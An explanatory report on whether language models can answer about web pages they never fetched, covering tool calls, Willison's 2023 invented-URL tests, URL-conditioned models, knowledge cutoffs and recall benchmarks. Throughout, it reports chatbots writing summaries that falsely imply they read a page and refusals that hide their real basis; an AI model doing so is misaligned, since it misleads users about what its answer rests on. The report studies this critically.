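# Can language models accurately answer questions about content they cannot access?

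## What a model has in front of it when a user pastes a URL

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce a likely continuation of the text it is given. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, the assistants made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all run on such models. People routinely give these assistants a web address to summarize, an attachment, or a question about a picture. If no software opens the page or the upload fails, the model doesn't receive the material. It may still answer, sometimes correctly, in the same tone it would use if it had the material.

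In this report, a fabricated summary is a description of a page, file or image that a model presents as if it had read the content, when it never received it. ChatGPT had no web access in its first months, but many users believed its fabricated summaries were real. In *ChatGPT couldn’t access the internet*, the software developer Simon Willison (2023) called the belief that it could open URLs a very common misconception, and admitted that he had nearly fallen for it himself despite having used ChatGPT since its launch. ChatGPT has since gained web browsing, as he noted in an August 2024 update. Pasting a URL can now produce different results, depending on the software around the model.

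### The address as text

A web browser uses a URL, the address of a web page, to request the page from a server, but a language model processes the URL as text, like the rest of the user's message. Software first splits the message into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. From these, the model computes which token is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats until the reply is complete. No step in this process opens a connection to a server.

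A model's context is all the text and images it is given for one reply: the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, any files, and any results that software has added. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares this to a working memory, separate from the text the model was trained on. A web page is in the context only if a program has retrieved it (a step called a fetch) and put its text there.

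A URL contains very little text compared with the page it points to. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* lists about 2,500 tokens for an average 10 kB web page and about 125,000 for a research paper in PDF. The tool accepts URLs of up to 250 characters, or about 60 tokens at the same rate, and most URLs are shorter. A sample usage record in *URL context*, Google's guide to a similar tool, shows 27 tokens for the prompt, which is all the model would have had without the fetch, and 10,309 for the retrieved material.

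### How a tool call works

A model produces only tokens, so it cannot fetch anything by itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains how it can use outside software instead. The developer first describes the available tools to the model, including the form their inputs must take. If the model then outputs a tool call (a structured request for outside software to act), that software runs the operation and adds the result, or an error, to the context, and the model continues from there. The developer's own program runs some tools, and Anthropic's servers run web fetch.

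Anthropic's *Web search and web fetch* distinguishes a search, which returns ranked results for a query, from a fetch, which retrieves the contents of one specific URL. If a model searches for the words in a URL, its context may well contain other outlets' coverage of the same event but not the article at that URL.

### One request in three set-ups

Suppose a user writes "Summarise this article" and pastes a local newspaper URL that ends with the date 14 September 2026 and the words "council-approves-bike-lane-budget". The information available to the model depends on the set-up.

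| Set-up | What the context contains when the model writes its answer |
|---|---|
| No tools | The developer's instructions, if any; the request; the URL |
| Fetch succeeds | The same, plus the tool's description, the tool call, and the page's text |
| Fetch fails | The same as with no tools, plus the tool's description, the tool call, and an error code |

A model without tools can still easily produce a summary, because a summary is a likely continuation of "Summarise this article" and the URL supplies a topic, a date and a kind of publication for it to include. The model may instead produce a statement that it cannot open links, if training has made that response likely.

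Even a developer can mistake a guess from the URL for a reading of the page. In *Reliably reading URL content*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user called deg described building a browser extension that added the current tab's address to each prompt. It seemed to deg that GPT-4o could read the pages, at least most of the time, while the smaller GPT-4o mini was guessing from the URL. Another member replied that OpenAI's API had no way of retrieving pages at the time, so both models had been guessing, and GPT-4o had guessed better. Deg had also instructed the model to rely strictly on the page's contents and not to guess from the URL, and found that this helped a little. Such an instruction may make a refusal more likely, but it cannot put the page into the context. This is one person's account, and it doesn't include a count of correct and incorrect replies.

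When a fetch succeeds, Anthropic's tool returns the page's text, URL, title and time of retrieval. The model can still end up with only part of the article, or an earlier version of it. The tool cuts off pages that exceed a length the developer has set, and it may return a stored copy older than the live page. A newer version also lets Claude write code that filters a page before the text enters the context. The tool does not support sites that build their pages dynamically with JavaScript.

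When a fetch fails, the model's context contains a short error code instead of the page, such as "url_not_accessible" when the site returns an error or "unsupported_content_type" when the file is neither text nor PDF. Anthropic's API still returns HTTP status 200, which indicates success, and puts the error in the body of the response. A program that checks only the status will miss the error, and what the user learns then depends on what the model writes next. Fabricating a summary after a failed fetch seems worse than fabricating one without tools, because the context contains clear evidence that the page did not arrive.

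A model with a search tool may not use it. OpenAI's *Web search*, the guide for its Responses API (an interface through which developers send requests to its models), says the model chooses whether to search. If it doesn't search, it answers from the same material as a model with no tools, plus a description of the unused tool. Developers can check whether the model searched without relying on the wording of its reply. The Responses API lists searches as separate items in its output, and with reasoning models it also lists opened pages. Google's URL context tool returns a status for each address it tried.

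### Web access by default in 2026

The main consumer apps now have web access, with exceptions that users may not know about. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, search is available on every plan and without signing in, and ChatGPT may search automatically when a question would benefit from current information. But users can lose search when they reach their plan's usage limit, and employees don't have it if their administrator hasn't enabled it. OpenAI also says that in some restricted workspaces, ChatGPT uses cached results or has no search.

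According to Anthropic's *Enable and use web search*, Claude can retrieve the page at a pasted URL when web search is on. The older version of the app has a search switch in each chat, while the newer one has none and Claude searches when that helps. On Team and Enterprise plans, an owner must first enable search for the whole organisation.

Google states that the Gemini app can always use public information from Google Search, even when the user is signed out. Access to search does not by itself establish that the app opens a given URL. Not all responses include links, either. According to Google's *View related sources from Gemini Apps*, if the Sources button is missing, Gemini provided none for that response.

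Developer interfaces usually leave web access off by default. In OpenAI's Agents API, built-in search is off unless the developer lists it among the tools, and OpenAI's *Web search* guide for that interface warns that "Asking for a search in the prompt does not turn it on." Anthropic's web fetch, Google's URL context and the separate tool that connects Gemini to Google's search engine also work only when the developer adds them to the request. The search models in OpenAI's older Chat Completions interface are an exception, since they search before every response.

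The same model may be able to open a URL in its maker's own app but not in another company's product, even though the user sees a text box in both.

### What an answer can rest on

Page text from a fetch is the obvious basis for a summary. Without it, three others remain, and a fluent answer may mix them.

One source is memory from training. Anthropic's *Parametric memory and context* uses the term parametric memory for facts that a model can recite because training left them in its weights, the numbers that determine its output. These facts are a by-product of learning to predict text. If a page was in the training data, or many other pages reported the same thing, a model may be able to say a good deal about it without opening it. This source ends at the knowledge cutoff, the date after which the training data holds little or nothing. The memory of a model with a cutoff in early 2026 cannot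 include an article of 14 September. It might include the newspaper, the council and an earlier quarrel about bike lanes, which is enough for a paragraph of believable background.

Search tools exist partly to fill this gap. OpenAI says that when search is available and a prompt asks for something past the cutoff, the model will "typically" use it, which implies that it may not always do so.

The model can also infer some of an article's content from its URL. The words "council-approves-bike-lane-budget" identify the main event, the date shows roughly when it happened, and the domain suggests the article's length and style. The URL doesn't include the amount of money, the vote count or the names of those who objected. If the model includes these details in a summary, it either took them from another source or made them up.

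The user's message is the last source of information, and it is easy to overlook. Someone who writes "Summarise this article about the council cutting the cycling budget to pay for flood repairs" has already supplied most of a summary. If the model repeats those details in a better order, the user may think it read the page.

### Correct answers and honest ones

In the research, a hallucination is output that states something false or unsupported as fact, so a fabricated summary is a hallucination even if every sentence in it turns out to be true. Anthropic uses the narrower term input hallucination for a model that misdescribes its own context, by inventing missing content or by claiming tools it lacks. It reports on this in its system cards, the documents a developer publishes with a model on its tests and safety findings. Abstention means declining to answer, or saying what is missing,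 instead of guessing.

Calibration is the match between the confidence a model states and the share of its answers that are correct. For a perfectly calibrated model, and for every level of confidence *p*,

P(answer is correct | stated confidence = *p*) = *p*.

If a model attaches 80% confidence to each of a hundred answers and 80 of them are right, it is calibrated at that level. If only 55 are right, it is overconfident. Fabricated summaries seldom include a percentage, but a flat statement of what "the article reports" conveys near certainty, which is rarely justified when the model is guessing from a URL.

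Whether an answer about a page, file or image is correct is a separate question from whether the model says honestly what the answer is based on. Someone can settle the first by comparing the answer with the page, but the second requires a comparison with the record of what was in the context, which the page doesn't show.

Whether an answer is correct is a separate question from whether the model is honest about its basis. Given the bike-lane address and no tools, a model might write that it cannot open the link, but that the wording suggests the council approved the money. If the article actually reports that a committee approved the budget and the full council has yet to vote, the guess is wrong, but the model was honest about its basis. The model might instead write, "The article reports that the council approved funding for new bike lanes." Even if that summary is correct, it falsely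 implies that the model read the article.

A well-calibrated model can still mislead users about whether it has read a page. It could put 60% confidence on each summary of a page it hasn't seen, be right 60% of the time, and claim each time to have read the page. Users would have a fair idea of how often the summaries were right, but would not know that pasting in the article's text would improve them.

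## Four invented news URLs, 2023: a summary written from the address alone

Willison included an experiment with his warning that ChatGPT could not open URLs. On 10 March 2023, when ChatGPT had no web access, he gave it four made-up URLs for articles in the science section of Ars Technica, a technology news site, and asked it to summarize them. Each URL had Taylor Swift's name in the title words, and none led to a page.

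One URL, dated March 2023, ended in "Taylor-Swift-is-secretly-a-panda". ChatGPT declined to summarize the article, calling it "entirely fictional". Another URL was about Swift discovering a new breed of panda. ChatGPT called that article fictitious too, added that Ars Technica does not publish fake news, and suggested that Willison might have clicked on a piece of satire. For a URL about Swift arguing for science education, ChatGPT replied that this was a hypothetical article from the future, about an event in March 2023 that had not happened yet, although it was already March 2023.

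Willison then changed only the year in the science-education URL, to 2021. This time ChatGPT produced a summary, although no such article existed. It described an article about a tweet Swift had posted for the National Science Teaching Association's conference, in which she stressed the importance of science education and thanked science teachers. ChatGPT added as background that she had supported the 2017 March for Science and criticized climate-change denial among politicians, and it ended with the good that celebrity endorsements can do.

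ChatGPT numbered the prompts in Willison's screenshots 1/4 to 4/4, which is how it labelled successive edits of one message. The earlier refusals were therefore probably not in the context when it wrote the summary. Willison shows only one reply per URL, so the experiment shows that ChatGPT could write a summary from a URL alone, but not how often it did.

GPT-4 became available in preview soon afterwards, and Willison gave it the 2021 URL. It described an op-ed that Swift had written for Ars Technica. Given the URL of a Microsoft list of processors, it replied that it could not access live websites. Willison found no pattern in when it refused and when it invented an answer.

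This no longer applies to ChatGPT. Within weeks, OpenAI added a test version of browsing that displayed a notice when it had opened a page. In August 2024, Willison changed "can't" to "couldn't" in his title and warned that other tools might still behave the old way. Even a model with web access can end up with little more than the URL. In *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, Zhang (2026) found that 20.9% of the pages downloaded with a success code lacked their main content.

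### Why the refusals looked like evidence of access

Willison set out to show that ChatGPT could not read URLs, but its first two refusals still gave him "a moment of doubt". A program that refuses absurd links and summarizes ordinary ones seems to be checking them, while one that summarizes every URL will eventually make users suspicious.

Requesting the four pages would have returned the same "not found" error each time, but ChatGPT's replies varied with the plausibility of the story. It refused to summarize the story about pandas and one about an event dated later than its training data, but it agreed to summarize the same event with an earlier date. It could do this from the text of the URLs and what it had learned in training. None of its replies mentioned the real obstacle, which was that it could not open any of the links.

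The panda refusals were correct in one respect, because no such articles existed. But ChatGPT couldn't look for them, and a reader would naturally assume it had looked, so a refusal can mislead people about its basis just as a summary can.

Another developer at first drew the wrong conclusion in the same month. In Pixeljets' *GPT "summarize this url" prompt is broken, and I fixed it* (2023), he recalled that ChatGPT had summarized a news story only hours old and then rejected a broken link, which seemed to mean there was "a web scraper underneath". In a new conversation, it summarized a URL that he had broken by adding an innocent word. He thought it had rejected the earlier link because the rest of the chat made that link look wrong. He had a commercial reason to publicize the problem, since he was promoting his own service for extracting text from web pages, but his account agrees with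 Willison's.

Some refusals wrongly implied that a different link would work. When Willison pasted a public link to a Google document, ChatGPT said it could not access the document and asked for the text or "a publicly accessible link". Another public link would not have helped, so he would have had to paste in the text.

The wording of a request can also affect what a model claims about its access. In *Web Intellectual Property at Risk* (2025), Gemini replied that it could not access specific URLs when researchers asked it to "retrieve information" from a personal web page. When they asked it to "tell me about" a page, it described the owner's professional activities. It failed with a page about a fictional person, even though the URL was correct. The researchers took this to mean that Gemini could retrieve material about real people whom search engines had indexed, but memory from training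 could produce a similar pattern. Either way, Gemini's statement that it could not access URLs did not reliably predict whether it would describe a page.

Microsoft's Bing chatbot handled the 2021 Swift URL better. It could use stored copies of pages from Bing's search index but had none for this URL, so it relied on the title words in the address, as ChatGPT had. It searched for those words, told Willison that the article was not available, and offered a summary of other sources on Swift and science education. The summary was thin (it mentioned an honorary doctorate and the natural landscapes on one of her albums), but Willison could see where it came from.

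### How the words of a URL narrow the text

Once the request has made a summary the likely reply, each part of the URL makes some summaries likelier than others.

The publisher's name comes first, and Ars Technica makes sober reporting on science and technology more likely than gossip or jokes. Willison suggested trying this with two invented stories about angry Nickelback fans demanding refunds, one at the *New York Times* and one at the satirical site *The Onion*. The section name, "science", narrows the subject, and the date makes people and events from that period more likely. The title words supply a person, an action and a topic, and "argues for" suggests advocacy rather than, say, a discovery.

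After that, the model's own sentences begin to shape what it writes next. Once ChatGPT had written that Swift made her point in a tweet, a conference of science teachers was a likely occasion for it, though nothing in the URL refers to a conference. A detail like this can fit perfectly with the surrounding text because the model generated it to fit.

Researchers had built this relationship into a model on purpose four years earlier. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, trained a model with 1.63 billion parameters on text that began with a label for its source or type. For one large collection of web pages, the label was the URL of each page. If *c* is the label and *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ are the tokens of the text, the model learns

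p(x | c) = ∏ᵢ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, c).

The probability of a text given its URL is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each of which depends on the URL and the tokens before it. Training raises the probability of the text that followed each URL in the training data, so the model learns what kind of text tends to follow a given domain, date or title, and can apply this to new URLs.

Keskar and colleagues used invented CNN links to show that a model can generate text from a web address alone, much as Willison later did with Ars Technica links. They kept the title words "us-president-meets-british-pm" and the date 20 September, and changed only the year. For 2007 the model wrote about George W. Bush and Tony Blair, for 2014 about Barack Obama and David Cameron, and for 2018 about Donald Trump and Theresa May. When the title words were "star-spotted", the model wrote an astronomy story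 for a CNN address and reported a sighting of the actress Winona Ryder for an entertainment site's address. For an interview with George Clooney, it wrote about his acting career when the address included "style" and about the Trump administration when it included "politics".

The year in the URL was enough for the model to name the right president in all three stories, but some other details are wrong. Blair had left office in June 2007, so the British prime minister that September was Gordon Brown. The 2018 story describes a first meeting between Trump and May, who had already met in January 2017. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate control over the text and did not measure how often the text was true.

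Tests of a second model from 2019, Grover, measured how much such clues help. In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) trained Grover on news articles with separate fields for the domain, date, authors and headline, so that it could write an article from those fields alone. It did not use the full URL, but a descriptive news URL often contains three of the four. The researchers tested it on articles from April 2019, after its training data ended, so it could not have remembered them.

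Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step, so a lower number means the model predicts the real article better. Giving Grover the four fields lowered its perplexity on the body of the article by 0.6 to 0.9 points. For the largest version, which reached 8.7, a drop of that size removes only about 3 to 4% of the uncertainty per token, so most of the article is still left to guess. That figure is an average over the whole article, and the fields probably help most in the opening sentences, before the article's own text has made the subject clear.

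Readers may not notice, because it is much easier to check an article against its headline than against the facts. When Zellers and colleagues asked people to rate from 1 to 3 how well propaganda articles fitted their headline, date and author, articles by Grover averaged 2.64 and articles by humans averaged 2.85.

Researchers still put URLs in front of training documents, now mainly to make training more efficient. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained this way on 60 billion tokens did as well on later tests as one trained on 100 billion without URLs. This gain does not necessarily come from the words in the URL. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) replaced each URL with a random string and got equally good results, apparently because the strings still showed which documents belonged together. But *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that full URLs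 helped more than domains alone.

None of this establishes how OpenAI trained ChatGPT. But a model doesn't need special training to learn what a URL suggests about a page's content, since ordinary web pages are full of links next to headlines, quotations and summaries.

### What a URL settles and what it leaves open

How much a model can infer from a URL depends on the URL and the question. The URL of the invented local newspaper article from earlier contains the date 14 September 2026 and the words "council-approves-bike-lane-budget". A second invented page from the same newspaper has only the word "article" and an eight-digit ID number in its URL. The table sorts ten questions about each page. "Guessable" means that one answer is clearly more likely than the others, and "open" means that the URL gives little or no help.

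| Question | URL with date and title words | URL with only an ID number |
|---|---|---|
| Which newspaper published it? | In the URL | In the URL |
| What date does it carry? | In the URL | Open |
| What is it about? | In the URL | Open |
| What did the council decide? | In the URL | Open |
| Is it a news report or an opinion piece? | Guessable: a report | Guessable: a report |
| Is it about the newspaper's own area? | Guessable: yes | Guessable: yes |
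| Did anyone object to the plan? | Guessable: yes, over cost or parking | Open |
| How much money did the council approve? | Open | Open |
| How did the members vote? | Open | Open |
| Whom does the article quote? | Open | Open |

The descriptive URL contains four of the answers and makes three more guessable. The URL with the ID number contains one and makes two guessable, and neither guess is specific to the page. Even the answers in a URL can be wrong, because they come from the headline, which can overstate what the article says. Training can help with some of the open questions. A model that learned the mayor's name in training has a fair chance of naming someone the article quotes.

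ChatGPT and GPT-4 also both invented summaries of the 2021 Swift URL. Both had Swift promoting science education, which was in the URL, and both mentioned climate change, an easy guess for a celebrity speaking up for science. The URL didn't specify where she did this, and ChatGPT said it was in a tweet while GPT-4 said it was in an op-ed. When two models agree on a detail, they may have just made the same easy guess.

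This helps to explain how GPT-4o fooled deg, the developer whose browser extension sent it URLs without the pages. Deg found it "scarily impressive" how often the model could produce "plausible brief summaries". A brief summary may need only the publisher, the subject and the main event, and a descriptive URL can supply all three. Deg saw this as a sign of "how much of what we see in this world is redundant". Many headlines and opening sentences are redundant in this way, but details such as vote counts are not.

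Compared with GPT-4o mini, the better model was also the more misleading one, because its greater accuracy made the missing text harder to notice.

Deg's instruction not to guess from the URL probably helped so little because deg worded it as if the model had the page. A model asked for a strictly faithful summary can write something that only sounds like one. Telling the model what to write if the context contains no page text might help more, though deg did not report trying this.

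### How often answers from a URL alone are right

People were measuring how much a URL reveals long before chatbots. In *Purely URL-based Topic Classification*, Baykan, Henzinger and colleagues (2009) trained simple classifiers to decide from a URL whether a page belonged to a given topic, such as sports or health. They used 1.5 million pages that a human-edited web directory had sorted into 15 topics. They scored the classifiers by F-measure, which combines the share of a topic's pages that a classifier finds with the share of its positive answers that are correct. The average was 82.4 out of 100, compared with 66 for a classifier that always answers "yes". On a balanced set of pages, about 83% of the yes-or-no decisions were right.

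Adding a short human-written description of the page raised the score to about 94. Much of the remaining difficulty came from URLs with no useful words. The researchers gave the example of the site of a business called yuzutree, which they considered impossible to classify correctly unless the training data contained another URL from the same site.

*LLM-Based Website Classification for Targeted Web Measurements* (Bozzolan, Calzavara and Cazzaro, 2025) contains the nearest recent measurement with language models. Its August 2026 version compares five openly available models, including Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, with and without access to the website. The models had to say whether a site belonged to a government, which country it mainly served, and which of 13 categories it fell into. The figures below are ranges across the five models. They show the share of correct answers,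 except in the last row, which shows the overlap between the model's answer and the correct categories because a site can have more than one.

| Task | URL only | With access to the site |
|---|---|---|
| Government site or not | 0.92–0.95 | 0.95–0.97 |
| The same, without sites on government domains such as .gov | 0.88–0.93 | 0.93–0.95 |
| Main country, all sites | 0.79–0.84 | 0.89–0.96 |
| Main country, sites on generic domains such as .com | 0.39–0.53 | 0.69–0.91 |
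| Category of site | 0.44–0.59 | 0.56–0.71 |

The models did best when the URL more or less contained the answer. A German site, for example, usually ends in .de, which a model can recognize without knowing anything about the page. On generic domains, which lack this clue, the best model without access was right about half the time, while the best with access reached about 90%. The scores for government sites outside government domains are less impressive than they look. Roughly four in five sites in that group were not government sites, so a model that always answered "no" would have scored about 0.8.

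These results apply only loosely to summaries. Bozzolan and colleagues asked for one or a few labels for a whole website, while a summary makes many claims about a single page. An article's URL may contain a whole headline, which a site's home address does not. The models may also have remembered some of the sites from training. When models had access to a site, the researchers could not force them to open it before answering, so the table may understate how much reading the site helps.

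A limited search found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that graded a model's summaries of real pages it had not fetched, so there is no good figure for how many of the claims in such summaries are true. To get one, researchers would need pages published after the model's knowledge cutoff, as Zellers and colleagues had for Grover. With older pages, they could not tell whether the model had guessed well from the URL or remembered the article.

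## Pages seen in training: what a model remembers and where its knowledge ends

A model without web access can still be right about a page if the page, or text about it, was in its training data. One of Willison's examples from March 2023 was a request for ChatGPT to list the processors on a Microsoft page whose URL ended in "windows-11-22h2-supported-intel-processors". The page's date shows that ChatGPT could not have seen it in training, but ChatGPT produced a list as if it had read the page. Willison didn't reproduce the list, so nobody can compare it with the page.

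Microsoft began releasing version 22H2 of Windows 11 in September 2022. According to Neowin's *Microsoft quietly updates Windows 11 22H2 AMD and Intel supported CPUs*, Microsoft published a separate processor list for it about a month later. Windows Latest's *Windows 11 requirements* (2022) also dates the new documentation to October. OpenAI gave September 2021 as the cutoff of ChatGPT's model. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) tested a later version of that model on dated news questions. Its scores fell on questions about news from September 2021 and again on those from April 2022, which is still six months before Microsoft published the list.

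ChatGPT could have seen an earlier list, though. Microsoft had published one for the original Windows 11 by the summer of 2021 and announced a few additions on 27 August in *Update on Windows 11 minimum system requirements* (2021). The requirements barely changed for 22H2, so a list recalled from 2021 could have mostly matched the 2022 page. It would have lacked Intel's 12th- and 13th-generation processors, unless ChatGPT guessed that the series continued.

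GPT-4 did better in the one run that Willison shows. It declined to open the page and gave September 2021 as the end of its training data. It then listed the 8th to 11th generations among the Intel processors that Windows 11 supported as of that date, and recommended visiting the page for the current list. The answer was correct but incomplete, since it left out the newer generations, which its training data could not have covered, and the few 7th-generation chips that Microsoft had added just before the cutoff. The user could see that the answer came from training data and why it might be out of date.

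Microsoft has kept changing these lists. It updated the 22H2 list in June 2023, according to BetaNews' *Microsoft updates Windows 11 system requirements and CPU support list* (2023). Windows Central's *Latest Windows 11 update did not end support for older Intel chips* explains that the list for a later version, 24H2, at one point omitted many 8th- to 10th-generation Intel chips, and readers wrongly concluded that Windows 11 no longer supported them. Microsoft's *Windows 11 version 24H2 supported Intel processors* now includes those generations, with a note that the page is "continually updated". A model trained on the shorter list could repeat the readers' mistake, so even when a page was in the training data, the answer depends on which version the model remembers.

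### Which version a model remembers

*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) is an early systematic study of where a model's knowledge ends. It defines a model's effective cutoff for a resource, such as Wikipedia, as the date of the version that the model matches most closely. This date can differ from the cutoff the developer states, and one model can have different effective cutoffs for different resources.

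To find it, they collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured each model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every version. For tokens *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ, perplexity is

PPL = exp(−(1/n) ∑ᵢ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)).

Suppose a football club changed managers in 2021. A model trained mostly on older copies of the club's page will give the old manager's name a higher probability than the new one's, so older versions of the page will have lower perplexity. One name makes little difference, but thousands of pages, each edited many times, together produce a measurable pattern. Cheng and colleagues discarded the highest and lowest 2.5% of perplexity values for each month, averaged the rest, and took the month with the lowest average as the effective cutoff.

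Three open models trained on the Pile, a public text collection that includes a copy of Wikipedia from March 2020, had their lowest perplexity on Wikipedia versions from that month. The newest copy of Wikipedia in RedPajama's training data was from March 2023, but the model's perplexity was lowest on versions from mid-2019, almost four years earlier.

The researchers traced this gap to two causes. Much of RedPajama's training text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and a Common Crawl collection from 2023 still contains Wikipedia text dating back to 2016. The programs developers run to remove duplicates also missed many copies, including some that differed only in spacing. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's training data were versions from before 2023.

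A model can learn a page's text even when its developer has excluded the page's URL. FalconRW's developers excluded Wikipedia's own site from its training data, but other sites had copied the articles, and the model still best matched article versions from around January 2020.

Ordinary news articles don't accumulate monthly versions in this way. When Cheng and colleagues tested the Pile models on *New York Times* articles, perplexity rose for articles from early 2020, about when the models' web data ended. A stated cutoff may therefore be a better guide to a model's knowledge of news articles than to its knowledge of pages that people keep editing.

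Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a whole text, which isn't enough to tell how it will answer a question about one fact. Later work has examined such answers. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) studies models that hold both an outdated fact and its replacement but favour the outdated one. Models also make the opposite error. In an example from *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026), a model is asked what year the Tokyo Olympics were scheduled for as of 2019. The correct answer is 2020, but the model may answer 2021, the year to which the organizers later postponed them.

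In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026), models answered questions about current medical guidelines and about earlier versions, with the year of the earlier guideline in the question. Their accuracy on the earlier versions was 25% to 54% of their accuracy on the current ones. This result and RedPajama's bias toward old text come from studies that used different models, material and measures, so they don't necessarily conflict. Together they don't establish a general rule about whether models favor the old version or the new one.

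### What makes a page easy to recall

Each time a passage appears in training, the model's weights are adjusted to make that passage more likely. Cheng and colleagues saw the effect of repetition by comparing two versions of a model called Pythia. One was trained on the Pile, a dataset that included the same 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times, and it sharply matched Wikipedia as of that copy's month. The other was trained on the Pile with duplicates removed, and it had no sharp match and was closest to earlier versions of Wikipedia.

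Models probably know more about famous subjects mainly because the same facts are repeated across many pages. Hundreds of sites may report a large company's results, while a local council's budget may appear on only one. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research which found that models' knowledge of company finances varies with the attention a company gets from the market.

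Accuracy also depends on whether the question asks for the gist or the exact words. If a model gives each correct next token in a sentence a probability of 0.95, its chance of reproducing a 50-token sentence exactly is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. It can get the gist right far more often because there are many ways to state it. The model may therefore summarize a remembered article correctly and still invent the quotations. A list of processors also requires exact recall. gHacks' *Windows 11 supports these AMD, Intel and Qualcomm Processors* names the i5-1334U among the chips Microsoft added to the 22H2 list, and one wrong digit would make that entry wrong.

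### A test of recall with company earnings

Li and colleagues measured how well models recalled published facts. They gave each model only a company's name and a quarter, with no web access or tools, and asked for the company's earnings per share that quarter. An answer counted as correct if it was within 5 cents or 10% of the true figure, whichever was larger. The test covered 50 large US companies, and each model answered every question three times.

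The researchers had used other questions to find when each model's financial knowledge began to decline and when it reached its low point. They then compared each model's recall of results published before the decline with its recall of results published after the low point. They also gave the same questions to an older model, Qwen2.5-72B, to check whether the later ones were harder. The last column shows how much further each model's score fell than Qwen2.5-72B's.

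| Model | Correct, results from before the decline | Correct, results from after the low point | Extra fall, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87% | 31% | 47 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52% | 25% | 16 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 40% | 30% | 1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 21% | 14% | 3 |

Only the extra falls for Sol and Luna were statistically significant. Sol evidently remembered most of the earlier results, while Qwen3.8 remembered few, even though all of them were public before its knowledge began to decline. If a page is old enough for a model to have seen it, that is only a weak reason to expect a correct answer.

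Sol was still right about 31% of the later results. Some of these results may have been in its training data, but a company's earnings often resemble those of earlier quarters. A guess can therefore easily fall within 10% of the true figure, so a correct answer does not prove that the model remembered the announcement. The models had to give a number every time, so the test did not measure how often they would have declined to answer. It tested facts about prominent companies, and recall of exact wording or of obscure pages is probably worse.

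### Why a stated cutoff is only a rough guide

Developers usually state one cutoff date per model. Pęzik and colleagues compared these dates with the dates models gave for themselves and with the results of their own test. A language model drafted about 8,400 questions from news reports published between 2021 and 2025. The researchers checked these by hand, kept 1,713 (about seven per week), and told the tested models to write "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. The model that drafted the questions also scored the answers from 0 to 2, and an algorithm looked for dates at which the average score fell. Five of their results follow.

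| Model | Cutoff stated by developer | Cutoff stated by model | Measured falls in score | Questions declined after last fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | July 2024 | March and June 2024 | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023 and December 2024 | 95% |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 | 32% |
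| Gemma 3 4B | August 2024 | November 2023 | January 2024 | 13% |

Claude Sonnet 4's stated cutoff was within about a month of the last drop in its score, but its knowledge had become patchier long before that. Its average score was 1.25 until February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. For gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the measured cutoff was ten months before the stated one. These measurements are imperfect because training can make a model decline questions about recent events it has seen, so a drop in the score may reflect both missing knowledge and a habit of declining to answer.

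Li and colleagues avoided this by requiring an answer. They compiled 200 multiple-choice questions on financial facts for each month from January 2023 to September 2026, writing some of them with help from language models. They then fitted a curve to each model's monthly scores, with a high level, a decline and a low level. The curve for Claude Haiku 5.5 began to decline in October 2025 and reached its low level in June 2026, the same month as Anthropic's stated cutoff. People keep writing about an event for months or years after it happens, so a model trained soon after the event probably has fewer accounts of it in its training data.

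Some models' knowledge seems to extend past the stated date. OpenAI gives 16 February 2026 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30 April for GPT-6 Astra, but both reached their low level only in June. When the researchers repeated the analysis on different samples of their questions, Sol's date ranged from March to June, so its extra months are uncertain. A single date can also hide differences between subjects. Google states a cutoff of March 2026 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but January 2025 for some subjects.

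A model may know little even about a month that its training data covers. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly answered 37% of the questions for January 2025, a month just before its accuracy dropped. Random guessing would have scored 25%. If the model guessed at random whenever it didn't know, it knew only (0.37 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 16%, of the answers.

### Four kinds of page, and whether the model can tell them apart

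The table shows what training can contribute to an answer about a page that the model has not fetched.

| The page | What the model can answer | What could tell it which kind of page this is |
|---|---|---|
| Seen in training and unchanged | The gist, if recall is good; exact wording less often | Consistent recall suggests that it saw the text, but not that the page is unchanged |
| Seen in training and edited since | The old content, or a mixture of versions | Nothing in memory separates this from an unchanged page |
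| Older than the cutoff but never seen | Guesses from the URL, the user's message and related text | Details may vary when someone asks again |
| Newer than the cutoff | The same kinds of guess, with background that may be out of date | A date in the URL, if the model is right about its own cutoff |

If someone edits a page after a model's training ends, the model cannot detect the change. Its weights and the user's message are the same with or without the edit, so it will produce the same replies with the same probabilities. It can still warn that pages of this kind often change, as GPT-4 in effect did when it recommended checking Microsoft's site.

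Some evidence suggests that a model answers differently about texts it has seen than about texts that don't exist. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) had models generate titles of computer science papers and books, and used exact-match web searches to sort real titles from invented ones. They then asked the same model, in separate sessions, who had written each work. Models often named the correct authors for real works, but often gave different authors each time for invented ones.

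This check requires several sessions and a way to compare them, so a user who sees only one reply can't use it. It also works less well for web pages, because a model can make the same guess from a descriptive URL every time or consistently give outdated answers based on an old version in its training data. Agrawal and colleagues avoided the guessing problem by asking about authors, whom a title doesn't reveal. For a news article, the equivalent would be to ask for a vote count or the name of someone quoted.

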